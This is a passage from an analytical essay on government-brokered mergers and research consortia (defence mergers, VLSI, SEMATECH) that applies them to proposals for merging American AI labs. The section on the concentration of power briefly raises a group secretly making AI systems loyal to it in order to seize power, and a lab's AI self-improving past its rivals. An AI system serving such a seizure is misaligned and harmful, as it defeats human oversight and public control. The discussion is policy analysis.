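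Carril and Duggan also checked how often randomly invented mergers produced equally strong results. This happened 4 per cent of the time for competition and 7.6 per cent for contract type, so the finding on competition is more secure.

The mergers showed no sign of making weapons more expensive. Spending fell in the markets they affected more. The estimated fall was about 9 per cent when two firms with 10 per cent of the market each merged, but this result is only marginally significant. The records also don't show quantities, so spending may have fallen because the government bought fewer missiles. The government changed its contracts less often after awarding them, which suggests that renegotiation did not become more costly.

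A more direct analysis compared 118 large weapons programmes run by firms in the four mergers with 76 run by other firms. After a merger, a programme's estimated total cost was 1 to 2 per cent higher than the comparison would predict, and its annual cost growth was about 2 percentage points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The mergers may still have affected costs. The standard errors imply a margin of about 11 per cent either way, so the data are consistent with a 10 per cent increase or a 9 per cent decrease. The comparison would also miss an industry-wide price rise, which could happen if firms that had not merged also faced fewer rivals. Carril and Duggan accept this possibility but point out that costs did not rise sharply in either group.

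They think the government's power as a buyer held prices down. Lockheed Martin earned about 70 per cent of its revenue from the US government, so it could have lost the next order if it overcharged on one aircraft. Cost savings from the mergers could also have offset higher profit margins, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Economic theory suggests that prices should rise most for a customer that can't buy abroad. These results suggest that such a customer may still bargain well if the seller is equally dependent on it.

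### What the auditors found

In April 1998 the Defense Department expected to save a net $3.3 billion by 2000 from seven combinations of defence businesses. By the end of 1998 it estimated that it had saved $2.1 billion, nearly two-thirds of it from Lockheed's merger with Martin Marietta. GAO advised caution because the department had mostly estimated the savings with the same methods it had used to forecast them.

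GAO's *Defense Contractor Restructuring* (1998) confirmed that closing offices and cutting staff had lowered the firms' operating costs by hundreds of millions of dollars. The seven combinations eliminated about 18,000 jobs, according to GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1998).

Some of the savings would have happened without a merger. In 1995 Lockheed Martin attributed 1,153 support job cuts at its missile and space business to restructuring. Before the merger, Lockheed had already expected to cut 849 jobs there that year, and GAO estimated that 57.2 per cent of those, or about 486, were support jobs. On that basis, more than 40 per cent of the support job cuts were already planned, and the company may have overstated its savings by $170 million.

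It was even harder to tell whether savings reached the government through lower prices. Hughes sold the Army an anti-tank missile called the TOW. Its price fell from $16,800 to $15,677 after Hughes bought a rival's missile business, even though the Army ordered 30 per cent fewer. A year later the price was $19,498, because materials and subcontracted parts had become more expensive. Neither GAO nor Hughes could work out how much of the initial fall was due to the merger.

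The clearest case was a $48.5 million contract for self-propelled howitzers, in which an official had included a clause allowing the government to reduce the price after restructuring. The government recovered $1.8 million. But officials rarely used such clauses. On average, contractors took about 21 months from the announcement of a merger to include the savings in the rates they used to price new contracts. In the meantime, the department gave them more than 600 fixed-price contracts or modifications, worth about $3.9 billion. If costs fell during that time, the contractors could keep the difference.

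The audits are consistent with Carril and Duggan's results. The department estimated that the Lockheed merger had saved it about $1.4 billion by the end of 1997. If the company's contracts in those years were as large as in 2000, the saving was roughly 3 per cent of their value. A statistical comparison with a margin of 11 per cent could easily miss a saving of that size.

### Ordinary mergers in American manufacturing

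The economists Bruce Blonigen and Justin Pierce studied mergers across American manufacturing in a 2016 paper. They estimated each factory's productivity and its markup, the ratio of price to the cost of making one more unit, to separate efficiency from market power.

Few factories report that cost, so economists infer the markup from inputs:

markup = percentage rise in output from 1 per cent more materials ÷ materials' share of sales

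Suppose 1 per cent more materials raises a factory's output by 0.6 per cent, and materials cost half of what the factory earns from sales. The markup is 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2, so the price is 20 per cent above cost. If a new owner raises prices until materials cost only 40 per cent of sales, the markup becomes 1.5.

Blonigen and Pierce compared factories that changed hands in a merger with others that did not. Markups rose by 15 to 50 per cent on average, depending on the estimate, but productivity hardly changed. They also found little evidence that merged firms moved production to their better factories or saved on administration.

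These were ordinary mergers, which may bring more market power and smaller savings than government-arranged ones. The markup measure also has a weakness, because it assumes that a factory can't influence the price of its materials. If a merged firm forces its suppliers to accept lower prices, as Chinese cigarette makers did with tobacco farmers, part of that gain will look like a higher markup. Even so, this evidence gives little support to a government that expects a merger to make factories more productive.

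### National champions and industrial policy

*Industrial Policy for National Champions*, a 2011 volume edited by Oliver Falck, Christian Gollier and Ludger Woessmann, weighs the arguments for and against favouring large domestic firms. It is more useful for understanding why a champion might help or harm its country than for measuring what brokered mergers achieved.

Comparing countries gives a rough test of whether a country benefits from keeping the same leading firms. In 2008 Kathy Fogel, Randall Morck and Bernard Yeung compared the ten largest businesses in each of 44 countries in 1975 and 1996. Economies grew faster where more of the top ten had changed. The link was mainly with the decline of old giants rather than the rise of new ones.

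This is evidence against protecting champions for decades, but it doesn't measure mergers or subsidies. Causation could also run the other way, because fast growth creates new industries that displace old firms. Many large businesses on such lists never received special help from their governments.

Juhász, Lane and Rodrik's 2024 review is more favourable to industrial policy. They argue that older studies often suffered from selection bias and that newer ones deal with it better. In one example, Lane found that the heavy industries to which South Korea's government directed cheap credit in the 1970s grew faster than other industries, even after most of the support ended. But this is evidence about subsidised credit, and it doesn't show whether the government should have combined the firms that received it. The Japanese data on state support and the Chinese data on spreading subsidies also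 measure aid to industries, not mergers.

### What a convincing test needs

A study of a brokered merger needs a comparison group and a way to separate the merger's effect from that of any money that came with it. Suppose two icebreaker yards merge, receive a grant and cut their costs by 10 per cent, while an unmerged yard without a grant cuts its costs by 4 per cent. The 6-point difference could come from the merger, the grant or both. If another unmerged yard received the same grant and cut its costs by 7 per cent, the grant would account for 3 points and the merger for the other 3, assuming the yards were otherwise alike and the two effects add up.

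The study also has to cover a long enough period, because layoffs save money within months but a new aircraft can take more than a decade to develop.

| Study | What it measures | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Carril and Duggan | Mergers the government encouraged, with small payments | Less affected markets, and a merger that never happened |
| GAO | The same kind of merger | Mostly the firms' own forecasts |
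| Gaynor and colleagues | Mergers of English hospitals under government direction | Similar hospitals that did not merge |
| Blonigen and Pierce | Ordinary mergers | Factories not involved in a merger |
| Fogel, Morck and Yeung | How long large firms stay dominant | Other countries |
| Juhász and colleagues | Mostly subsidies and trade protection | Varies |

The best-supported finding is that defence mergers reduced competitive bidding. It rests on a good comparison group, and the payments were too small to explain it. The English hospital study also has a good comparison group, and its discouraging result on efficiency agrees with the weaker British studies of mergers in the 1960s and 1970s.

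The evidence on weapon costs shows only that there was no large increase in the first few years. The savings the auditors found were real, but some came from cuts that would have happened anyway. Neither finding accounts for the value of spare factories that could expand production in a war. Mullins blames the loss of that capacity mainly on decades of privatisation and cost-cutting, not on the dinner.

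None of these studies shows what the defence mergers did to innovation. Carril and Duggan's data end in September 2001, four years after the last of the mergers. A longer study would have to compare aircraft designed by merged firms with those designed by firms that stayed separate, but by 1998 the only three American suppliers of fixed-wing military aircraft left had all been through a merger.

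## Research consortia as an alternative to merger

The mergers of American weapons makers saved money but left the Defense Department with fewer bidders. A research consortium saves less but doesn't reduce the number of bidders, because its members share only early-stage research. Consortia usually last for a fixed term, and members can leave.

Suppose each of the three icebreaker yards spends $10 million a year on testing hull shapes and $50 million on docks and designers. A joint laboratory that tests hulls once for all three would save $20 million a year, but the yards would still pay for three sets of docks and designers. Merging the three into one yard could save up to $120 million a year, but would leave the country with one design team.

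The right to leave a consortium protects a firm from a bad deal, but it also makes the consortium fragile. A firm that can use the results without paying will prefer to let the others pay. Consortia therefore tend to rely on compulsory dues, public money or a period in which only members can use the results.

### Japan's VLSI project, 1976 to 1980

Very large scale integration (VLSI) means packing a very large number of transistors onto one chip. In 1975, rumours spread in Japan that IBM was planning a new range of computers built on such chips. Sakakibara (1983), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, traces the VLSI project to the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, which wanted one organisation to develop the technology. The computer makers opposed the idea, and even MITI, which had sorted them into pairs a few years earlier, expected trouble. The companies joined because they wanted the subsidy.

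The members were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. The project cost about 70 billion yen ($288 million) over four years, and the government lent about 30 billion yen of that interest-free. If the companies repaid the loans in full, the subsidy was only the interest they saved, although METI counts 29 billion yen as the government's share of the cost.

About 100 researchers worked together in a wing of NEC's research centre in Kawasaki. The companies had argued for half a year over the location. Sigurdson's *VLSI Revisited* (2004) notes that the laboratory had its own entrance and dining room, so that NEC would not gain from having it next door.

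The joint laboratory worked on problems all five companies had, mainly how to draw finer lines on silicon and grow better crystals. It left out design techniques because they were too close to the companies' products, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*. Two other laboratories did the applied research, one for Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and one for NEC and Toshiba. Their staff were scattered among the companies and exchanged little information.

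Yasuo Tarui, the joint laboratory's director, came from a government laboratory. He chose researchers by name, asked their employers to lend them, and mixed people from different companies in each team. The employers still evaluated their own staff, which reassured researchers who expected to return to their companies. Masato Nebashi, a retired MITI official, managed the project. One participant called his approach "management by whisky" because he drank with the researchers so often.

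The project produced more than 1,000 patent applications, about half of them from the joint laboratory. Inventors from different companies worked together on only 16 per cent of the applications. Tarui saw this as a sign of real cooperation, but most applications came from inventors working alone or with colleagues from their own firm.

By 1980 the researchers had built machines that used electron beams to draw lines a micrometre wide or less. Foreign companies' share of Japan's market for chip-making equipment had fallen from 70–80 per cent to about half. METI credits the project with helping to raise Japan's share of the world chip market from 28 per cent in 1975 to 52 per cent in 1988.

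It is hard to say how much of that rise the project caused, because all the leading Japanese computer makers belonged to it, and there is no similar firm outside it to compare them with. Electron beams were less necessary than the researchers had expected, because optical equipment kept improving. Some company insiders told Sigurdson that only Japan's equipment makers had benefited. Two of these, Nikon and Canon, had supplied the project without being members and soon took much of the world market for optical equipment from an American firm. Some researchers wanted a second stage, but the progress in optical equipment made it less urgent, and American trade officials were complaining about the subsidies.

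### What Japanese patents show about consortia

*When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, by the economists Branstetter and Sakakibara, uses a much larger sample. (This is Mariko Sakakibara, not the Kiyonori Sakakibara who studied the VLSI project.) Branstetter and Sakakibara collected data on Japanese government-sponsored consortia formed between 1980 and 1992, and matched about 145 of them to company records. Officials at Japan's patent office identified the types of patent that fit each consortium's goals. The economists then counted members' patents of those types before, during and after the consortium, and compared them with patents at similar firms that had not joined.

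In one comparison, members applied for about 63 per cent more of these patents than non-members in the year their consortium began, after allowing for earlier patenting. The joint research had barely started, so it can't explain much of this gap. Firms probably joined consortia in fields where they were already increasing their efforts. When Branstetter and Sakakibara controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gain from membership fell to about 5 per cent, measured by American patents. The smaller figure is more believable. ITIF's *Japanese Firms Increased Their Productivity in Robot Technology R&D* (2019) reports a larger gain, of 13 per cent, from government projects in robotics.

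Patents are also a weak measure here because many consortia owned the patents that came directly from their research, so members had reason to keep good ideas secret until the consortium ended. Members' lead over other firms did shrink around the time many consortia were closing, and then grew again.

Consortia got better results when their members worked on similar technologies. In one set of estimates, an increase of one standard deviation in technological similarity was associated with about 14 per cent more patents. An increase of one standard deviation in how often members competed in the same product markets was associated with about 8 per cent fewer, though this result did not hold in stricter tests. Consortia doing basic research did better than those doing applied research, and larger budgets made little difference.

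In theory, direct competitors may make poor research partners. If a shared discovery cuts every member's costs equally, competition forces them to pass the saving on to customers. No member gains much profit, so each has less reason to put in effort.

### SEMATECH

Fourteen American chip makers, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH in 1987 in response to Japanese competition. The Defense Department matched their contributions with up to $100 million a year. Each member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and lent engineers to a shared site in Austin, Texas. SEMATECH did not design or sell chips, and a member could leave after giving two years' notice.

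At first SEMATECH tried to develop better ways of making chips on its own production line. It then moved towards paying equipment makers to improve their machines. It spent less than $30 million on projects with these suppliers in 1989 and about $130 million, more than half its budget, in 1991. Better machines helped every member, and no member had to reveal how it ran its own factory.

SEMATECH lost some members because of the change. LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in 1992 and Harris in 1993, all questioning the new direction. They could still buy the improved machines, because SEMATECH had dropped a rule that made suppliers wait a year before selling to non-members.

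In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would give up the Defense Department's annual funding by fiscal year 1997. Few merged national champions have voluntarily given up public money. Doing so was easier for SEMATECH, which had no large workforce to protect and no products to sell at a loss. There was also reportedly an understanding from the beginning that the funding would stop after ten years if the consortium succeeded.

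### Less duplication or less effort?

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared research spending at SEMATECH's members with spending at other American chip makers between 1970 and 1993. Spending rose as a share of sales in both groups after SEMATECH began, but less among members. After adjusting for each firm's age and earlier spending, and for industry-wide changes, they estimated that membership lowered research spending by about 1.4 per cent of sales. Members in their data had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so the reduction came to about $300 million a year.

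This could be good news, because sharing lets a firm learn as much while spending less. Suppose 14 firms of equal size each contribute 1 per cent of their sales and the government matches the money. The joint budget then equals 28 per cent of one firm's sales. If a dollar of joint research is worth θ dollars of a member's own research, the member can cut its own research by 28θ per cent of sales and know just as much. It still pays dues of 1 per cent, so its total spending falls, as a percentage of sales, by

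28θ − 1

This equals 1.4 when θ is about 0.09, so joint research worth only nine cents on the dollar would be enough to explain the whole reduction without any loss of knowledge.

But members may also have tried less hard, since each would share its discoveries with rival members. Spending figures can't distinguish reduced effort from reduced duplication. If members had only stopped duplicating work, their technology should have improved as quickly as before. Irwin and Klenow looked at labour productivity, but it varied too much from year to year to settle the question. Members' profits rose relative to those of other firms, but a firm that cuts research will also look more profitable for a while.

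The National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* describes the estimated effect on spending as small and only marginally significant. The judgment about significance seems a little harsh, since most of the estimates are more than twice their standard errors. A more serious weakness is that the data covered only six of the fourteen members.

Japanese consortia apparently had the opposite effect on spending. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, found that firms that often joined consortia spent more on research and got more out of it. Firms also told the two economists that they often ran their own programme alongside a consortium when the consortium's technology looked commercially promising. This would explain the higher spending, but it also means firms kept duplicating the research they considered most valuable.

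The American chip industry recovered after 1987, and SEMATECH's members gave it some of the credit. One member called it "a key ingredient in the resurgence". Intel reportedly believed that it had saved $200–300 million through better production, in return for about $17 million a year. But the dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand was moving from memory chips to microprocessors, where American firms were strong. Irwin and Klenow think these changes may account for most of the recovery. The timing supports their view, because the industry's profits began to recover in 1988, before SEMATECH had time to improve production.

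### Why later Japanese consortia disappointed

From the mid-1990s, Japan tried to repeat the VLSI project with about a dozen chip consortia. Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, describes how chip makers joined the consortia but developed their next production processes separately. He quotes a comment that "really necessary and important technology" would not come from Selete or ASPLA, two of the main consortia. Selete and another consortium, MIRAI, did similar research on the same insulating materials in the same building, but their researchers learned of each other's results mainly at public seminars and conferences.

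Shared research had become harder to separate from each company's own designs. In the 1970s the width of the smallest line on a chip depended almost entirely on one type of machine, so the companies in the VLSI project could improve the machine without discussing their own chips. By the late 1990s the choice of material and the design of the transistor depended on each other, so companies could not solve the shared problem without revealing what made their own chips different.

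Fujimura prefers the approach of IMEC, a Belgian research centre. A company that makes a new machine can test it in a private room there. The company's staff run the machine, and IMEC's staff carry out all the other steps needed to make a test chip. Other members can trust the results without learning how the machine works.

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 to make advanced chips, is a hybrid of a consortium and a national champion. Eight companies, including Toyota, Sony and NTT, invested a combined 7.3 billion yen and kept their own businesses. But Rapidus intends to make and sell chips itself, and its technology comes largely from IBM. By 2025 the government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen, more than 200 times the founders' investment. Rapidus made its first trial transistors that year and planned mass production for 2027. With so much public money in one factory, the risk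 of a soft budget constraint is much greater than at SEMATECH.

### The closest AI equivalents

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced AI. Amazon and Meta joined later. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) reports that on 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models. The usual method of copying is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

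Sharing this information makes sense because each company sees only the accounts that copiers open with it. If one company reports a suspicious network, the others can check whether any of their customers belong to it. But Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports testimony by the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. He blamed antitrust concerns, which a bill introduced in July 2026 is meant to reduce.

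President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research, by executive order in November 2025. By the end of that year the Energy Department, which runs it, had signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Stewart and Maykish argue for a similar platform in *AI-for-Science* and call it a "Manhattan Project for the AI Era". The original Manhattan Project put scientists to work on one weapon, whereas the companies in the Genesis Mission mostly supply tools for other people's research.

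| Body | What it pools | What stays separate |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidus | Investors' money and the risk of building a factory | The investors' own research and products |
| Frontier Model Forum | Information about safety and security, including signs of copying | Models, computers, staff and training methods |
| Genesis Mission | Government computers and scientific data, combined with companies' AI tools | The companies' research on building better models |

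### Whether the conditions hold for AI labs

The VLSI project and SEMATECH each had an obvious foreign competitor to catch. Their members also had strong laboratories of their own and could use what they learned. Most importantly, the members could work on machines and materials that they all needed but none sold as a main product.

American AI labs also have a common foreign competitor, but they are ahead of it. *Research Collaboration in Japan* (Samuels 1987) explains that sharing existing knowledge appeals mainly to firms that have fallen behind, and quotes a participant in the VLSI project: "The weakest gained the most". Samuels thinks leading firms may still cooperate when they need to advance faster than any of them could alone. A lab that believes it can stay ahead by itself has little reason to cooperate.

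The labs also sell similar products to the same customers, and their most valuable research is about how to train better models. A chip maker that learned a new process usually had to buy machines and adjust a factory before benefiting. An AI lab might use a rival's training method on computers it already has, so a lab that shared its method could lose its lead within months. Training research therefore looks more like the work that Japanese chip makers withheld from their later consortia than like the VLSI project's work on electron-beam machines.

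Security and testing are better candidates. All the labs need to protect their models from theft, and a neutral centre could test each lab's unreleased models in private, much as IMEC tests machines. Safety research is harder to classify. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it safer, but also makes it a better product, so a lab may not want to share it.

Even a successful consortium of this kind would save the labs only a small part of their spending, because each would still train its own models. A government that wanted to end that duplication, or to have fewer companies racing to build the most capable model, would need the labs to give up much more of their independence.

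## Proposals to combine American AI labs, and how far the precedents apply

Some writers expect or want the American government to go further than a research consortium and create a single national project, in which one government-led organisation develops the country's most advanced AI in place of competing labs. Similar-sounding proposals, including public ownership, would not necessarily merge the labs.

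### Which proposals require a merger

The best-known prediction of a merger is in *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He forecast that within a few years the US government would start a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. He expected the leading labs to merge into it "voluntarily". A voluntary merger can still involve considerable pressure. American Marconi's shareholders voted for their company's merger in 1919, after the Navy had left it with few alternatives.

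*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies that would lead to a merger in stages. It would begin with a pilot project, grow according to the results, and "fold in remaining projects" only in the fourth of five phases. Access to advanced chips would be the main incentive to join. South Korea's business federation suggested a similarly gradual merger for LG and Hyundai in 1998, but the government did not wait for a gradual process.

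In October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff about three paths for AI that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The first is an international agency that would enforce safety standards, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. The second, which Altman calls the "Demis plan" after Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, would merge the main labs or channel their research through one international consortium that supplied models to member countries. In the third, one company's AI improves itself so quickly that the company can "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI.

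Only the Demis plan could involve a merger. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) reports that Altman favours the international agency and called the third route terrible. 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* adds that OpenAI has to decide within a year which route to promote. Altman told staff that the first two routes need wide coordination between companies or governments, and that OpenAI could not give ground to competitors in the meantime.

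The remaining proposals leave the number of labs open. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). But it also recommended long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would be closer to buying weapons from several contractors. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, is mainly about how to protect such a project from spies and keep control of what it builds.

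In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for nationalising the labs and giving their owners nothing, and suggests using the Defense Production Act to do it. His proposal is about ownership, and a government could seize OpenAI and Anthropic but still run them separately, as France did at first with Thomson and CGE. According to Internetua, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would nationalise the two labs only if they proved unviable in the market.

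Senator Mark Warner is sometimes credited with a passing thought about merging labs, but that is not a proposal. The bill he announced in July 2026 would require the government to test the most advanced models before companies deploy them, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026).

### Duplicated computing power and talent

Several labs now train similar models, each with its own chips and researchers. Pooling their chips would allow a larger training run than any one lab could manage. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that a national project with a budget similar to the Apollo programme's as a share of GDP could carry out a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. Such a run would use 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and would happen about two years earlier than the trend implies.

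The estimate depends on that budget, so it doesn't show what a merger alone would achieve. Belfield thinks a run of the same size would be possible by 2030 if existing trends continued, which implies growth of about 3.7 times a year since GPT-4. Suppose three equal labs merge and put all their chips into one run. The run would be three times as large, which the trend would have delivered anyway after

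log 3 ÷ log 3.7 ≈ 0.84 years

So the merger would bring the run forward by about ten months, but only once. The gain would be smaller still if the merged lab had to keep some chips to serve customers.

The most detailed comparison of one project with several is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought. It lists more bureaucracy and less innovation among the factors that could cancel out the benefit of pooling chips. It also explains why rising costs may still leave room for more than one lab. Suppose a frontier model costs $50 billion to develop and customers will pay $120 billion in total. Two labs that split the revenue equally would earn $60 billion each, so both could stay in business. The country would spend $50 billion more than it would with one lab, which is wasteful if the second lab only repeats the first one's work but may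 be worthwhile if it finds something the first would have missed.

Combining rivals can remove duplicated costs, as the American defence mergers did, although the savings were modest. But British aircraft groups and China's CRRC kept competing design teams for years after merging, and an AI project might do the same.

The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* calls a new Manhattan Project infeasible and prefers the model of the 2020 American vaccine programme. That programme coordinated the effort and spread federal money across several competing companies and vaccine technologies. It is a useful precedent for moving quickly without a merger, though a government can test a finished vaccine against a clear standard and cannot yet test a very capable AI system that way.

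### Slowing down safely

A lab that pauses to test a dangerous model may lose its lead to a lab that doesn't. Suppose the leading American lab is two months ahead of the next American lab and eight months ahead of the best Chinese one. Acting alone, it can pause for two months before losing first place, while a merged American project could pause for eight. Even if China sped up in response to the merger and cut the lead to four months, the project could still pause longer than the leading lab can now.

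This is the most attractive argument for a single project, but a law that made all the American labs pause together could give them the same eight months. Rivalry also has some benefits for safety. Forethought notes that competing labs have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products where customers can tell the difference. Supporters of a single project can reply that it is hard to regulate a new technology well, and Forethought concedes that regulation may fail to control the race. The choice therefore depends largely on whether a government that couldn't regulate three labs well could run a combined lab well.

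A project created to beat China might also be politically difficult to stop. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue against an AI Manhattan Project because they expect rival states to threaten sabotage, such as cyberattacks on the project or physical attacks on its data centres, rather than let the United States gain a decisive advantage. Forethought raises the possibility of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Either response might slow American development, but not in the safe way that supporters of a pause have in mind.

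Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a centralised project could make itself stop, without taking a position on whether to centralise. The project would define in advance which risks require a halt, and both its leaders and its technical staff could call an emergency pause. Before starting each new stage, it would need to make a positive case for safety, which a board of technical experts would have the legal power, granted by Congress, to refuse.

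No government in the earlier cases merged firms to make them more cautious. The nearest economic parallel is Nippon Steel, which restrained its investment after its merger while its competitors invested more. A slower American project could likewise lead Chinese labs to invest more. Governments do cancel projects, but Britain cancelled the TSR-2 aircraft because of its cost, not because it was dangerous.

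### Protecting the models from theft

A frontier model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a thief could copy. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that protecting the weights from a determined state may be impossible without government help. RAND's security scale has five levels, and according to Belfield no lab had reached the third by 2024. A lab at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, but not the best-equipped states.

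A merger would give thieves fewer targets. Suppose foreign spies have a 10 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from any one of three labs, independently of the others. The chance that they succeed at least once is

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

A single project would be safer than three separate labs if its risk was below their combined risk of 27 per cent. This would be true even if it attracted enough extra attacks to face double the risk that each lab faces today. However, if the government helped each of the three labs cut its risk to 3 per cent, their combined risk would be under 9 per cent without a merger. A thief who broke into one lab would also not get the secrets held only by the other two.

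Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government could not protect several labs, but admits it has no special expertise in security. It also points out that some risks grow with the number of people and buildings, so a national project might be easier to penetrate than the labs it replaced if it hired far more staff.

Past mergers offer no useful evidence on stopping theft. The US Navy helped create RCA to keep radio technology from a foreign buyer, which is a different problem. The Manhattan Project is a better comparison, although it did not merge rival companies. It was a single programme under military guard, and Soviet spies still obtained the design of the plutonium bomb.

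### Keeping the researchers and their knowledge

Supporters of a merger hope researchers would learn from results that the labs now keep from each other. Arrow's argument that research decisions should draw on all available information supports this hope. A merged project could also keep several teams. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each approach to alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, because nobody knows which approach will work. The teams would compare results regularly and could combine if one approach looked especially promising.

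But much of a lab's knowledge is tacit, meaning that its staff know how to do something without having written it down. A government can't transfer habits of work between organisations by order, as it can with chips. Researchers can also resign, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not generally enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Hyundai faced a similar loss of skilled staff when it merged with LG Semicon, although it still acquired the company's factories.

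Some would stay for the pay, the chips or the importance of the work, and a single project would leave them with no other American frontier lab to join. This might help the project retain staff, but it would weaken a useful check. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Ackerman recounts. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees that autumn, and that one of them said it was because they put safety first. Such people can now take their expertise to a competitor. In a national project, secrecy rules might stop them from even explaining why they left, which is why Hastings-Woodhouse wants protected ways to dissent.

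Past mergers suggest that loss of ability is a serious risk but not inevitable. GEC integrated quickly, while wiring trouble delayed Airbus's A380 by well over a year. An airliner can still sell after such a delay, but Schneier and Sanders observe that a new AI model may overtake its predecessor within months. If a merged lab spent a year deciding whose training methods to use, it could lose most of what it gained by pooling chips.

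### Government direction and the concentration of power

A government can pursue safety and national security even when they bring in no revenue. It can also set up fast lines of command. In 1959 American intelligence agencies introduced CRITIC, a system for urgent warnings, and within a year it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a similar system for reports of dangerous AI capabilities. CRITIC shows that a state can move information quickly, but not that it will make good decisions with it.

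Forethought's main objection to a single project is the power it would give whoever controlled it. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best models and could keep them for itself. It would also work more closely with the president and other officials than any of several labs could. Fewer outsiders would have the skills to discover that someone had secretly made its systems loyal to a small group. In the worst case, that group could use those systems to seize power permanently.

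As a safeguard, a project might do only the initial training and safety testing, then share its models with private companies that adapt and sell them. Congress could also forbid it to lobby or buy media companies. But a government can repeal such rules more easily than it can recreate a competitor, and Forethought asks what would make a very powerful project obey them. Mainly for this reason, it tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good.

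The case for a single project is stronger if power would concentrate anyway. One lab might use AI to improve AI and pull so far ahead that the others no longer mattered, as in Altman's third route. Forethought thinks rules could prevent this. One such rule would require the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best model. It is unclear whether a government could enforce this against a company that far ahead, and those who doubt it have more reason to prefer a public project from the start.

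R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues more broadly against state control, noting that every big change in communications technology has eventually led to calls for it. That history is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't show that AI poses the same risks as earlier technologies.

The precedents are discouraging on industrial grounds. MITI's plan would have kept Honda out of car making, and the US Navy soon regretted the monopoly it had helped to create. France did better with reactors and high-speed trains, where a public body bought the product and knew what it needed. An AI project that mainly served the government might fit that pattern. One that also had to satisfy private customers would be closer to France's failed national champion in computers. These cases offer no evidence about the risk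 of a coup, because a shipyard cannot replace the government, even if its monopoly lets it overcharge the navy.

### How the labs differ from earlier merged firms

| | Most earlier mergers | American AI labs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Shrinking, or too small for several firms | Growing |
| Main assets | Factories, designs and orders | Chips, staff and tacit knowledge |
| Useful life of a product | Years or decades | Often months |
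| Purpose of merging | Lower costs, more exports or survival | Possibly slower and more careful development |

As AI labs grow, persuading their owners to merge becomes more expensive. In June 2026 OpenAI became the third large AI company to prepare for a stock market debut, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). If a lab's owners valued independence at $1 trillion and their share of a merged project at $900 billion, grants or threats would have to make up the $100 billion difference. British aircraft makers in 1960 had much weaker alternatives to merging because their largest customer had cut its orders.

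Japan's carmakers in the 1960s are a better guide to how the labs might respond. They were growing, had many private customers and refused to merge. But the labs' position could change. Schneier and Sanders doubt that the labs can earn back their costs before cheaper Chinese models catch up. If investors came to agree, a merger would begin to look like the rescues of Bristol's aircraft business or Prince, and the usual warnings about selection bias and soft budgets would apply.

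The difference in purpose affects how to read almost all the evidence. Economists count lower output and slower product development as harms from a merger, but someone who wants AI to advance more carefully may count them as benefits. Studies of prices and costs can't show whether a merged lab would be more careful. The English hospital mergers offer a little evidence, since they brought no clear improvement in clinical quality. Treating patients is very different from developing AI, but that result doesn't support the idea that a larger public organisation is safer simply because it has fewer rivals.

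### The government's position in late 2026

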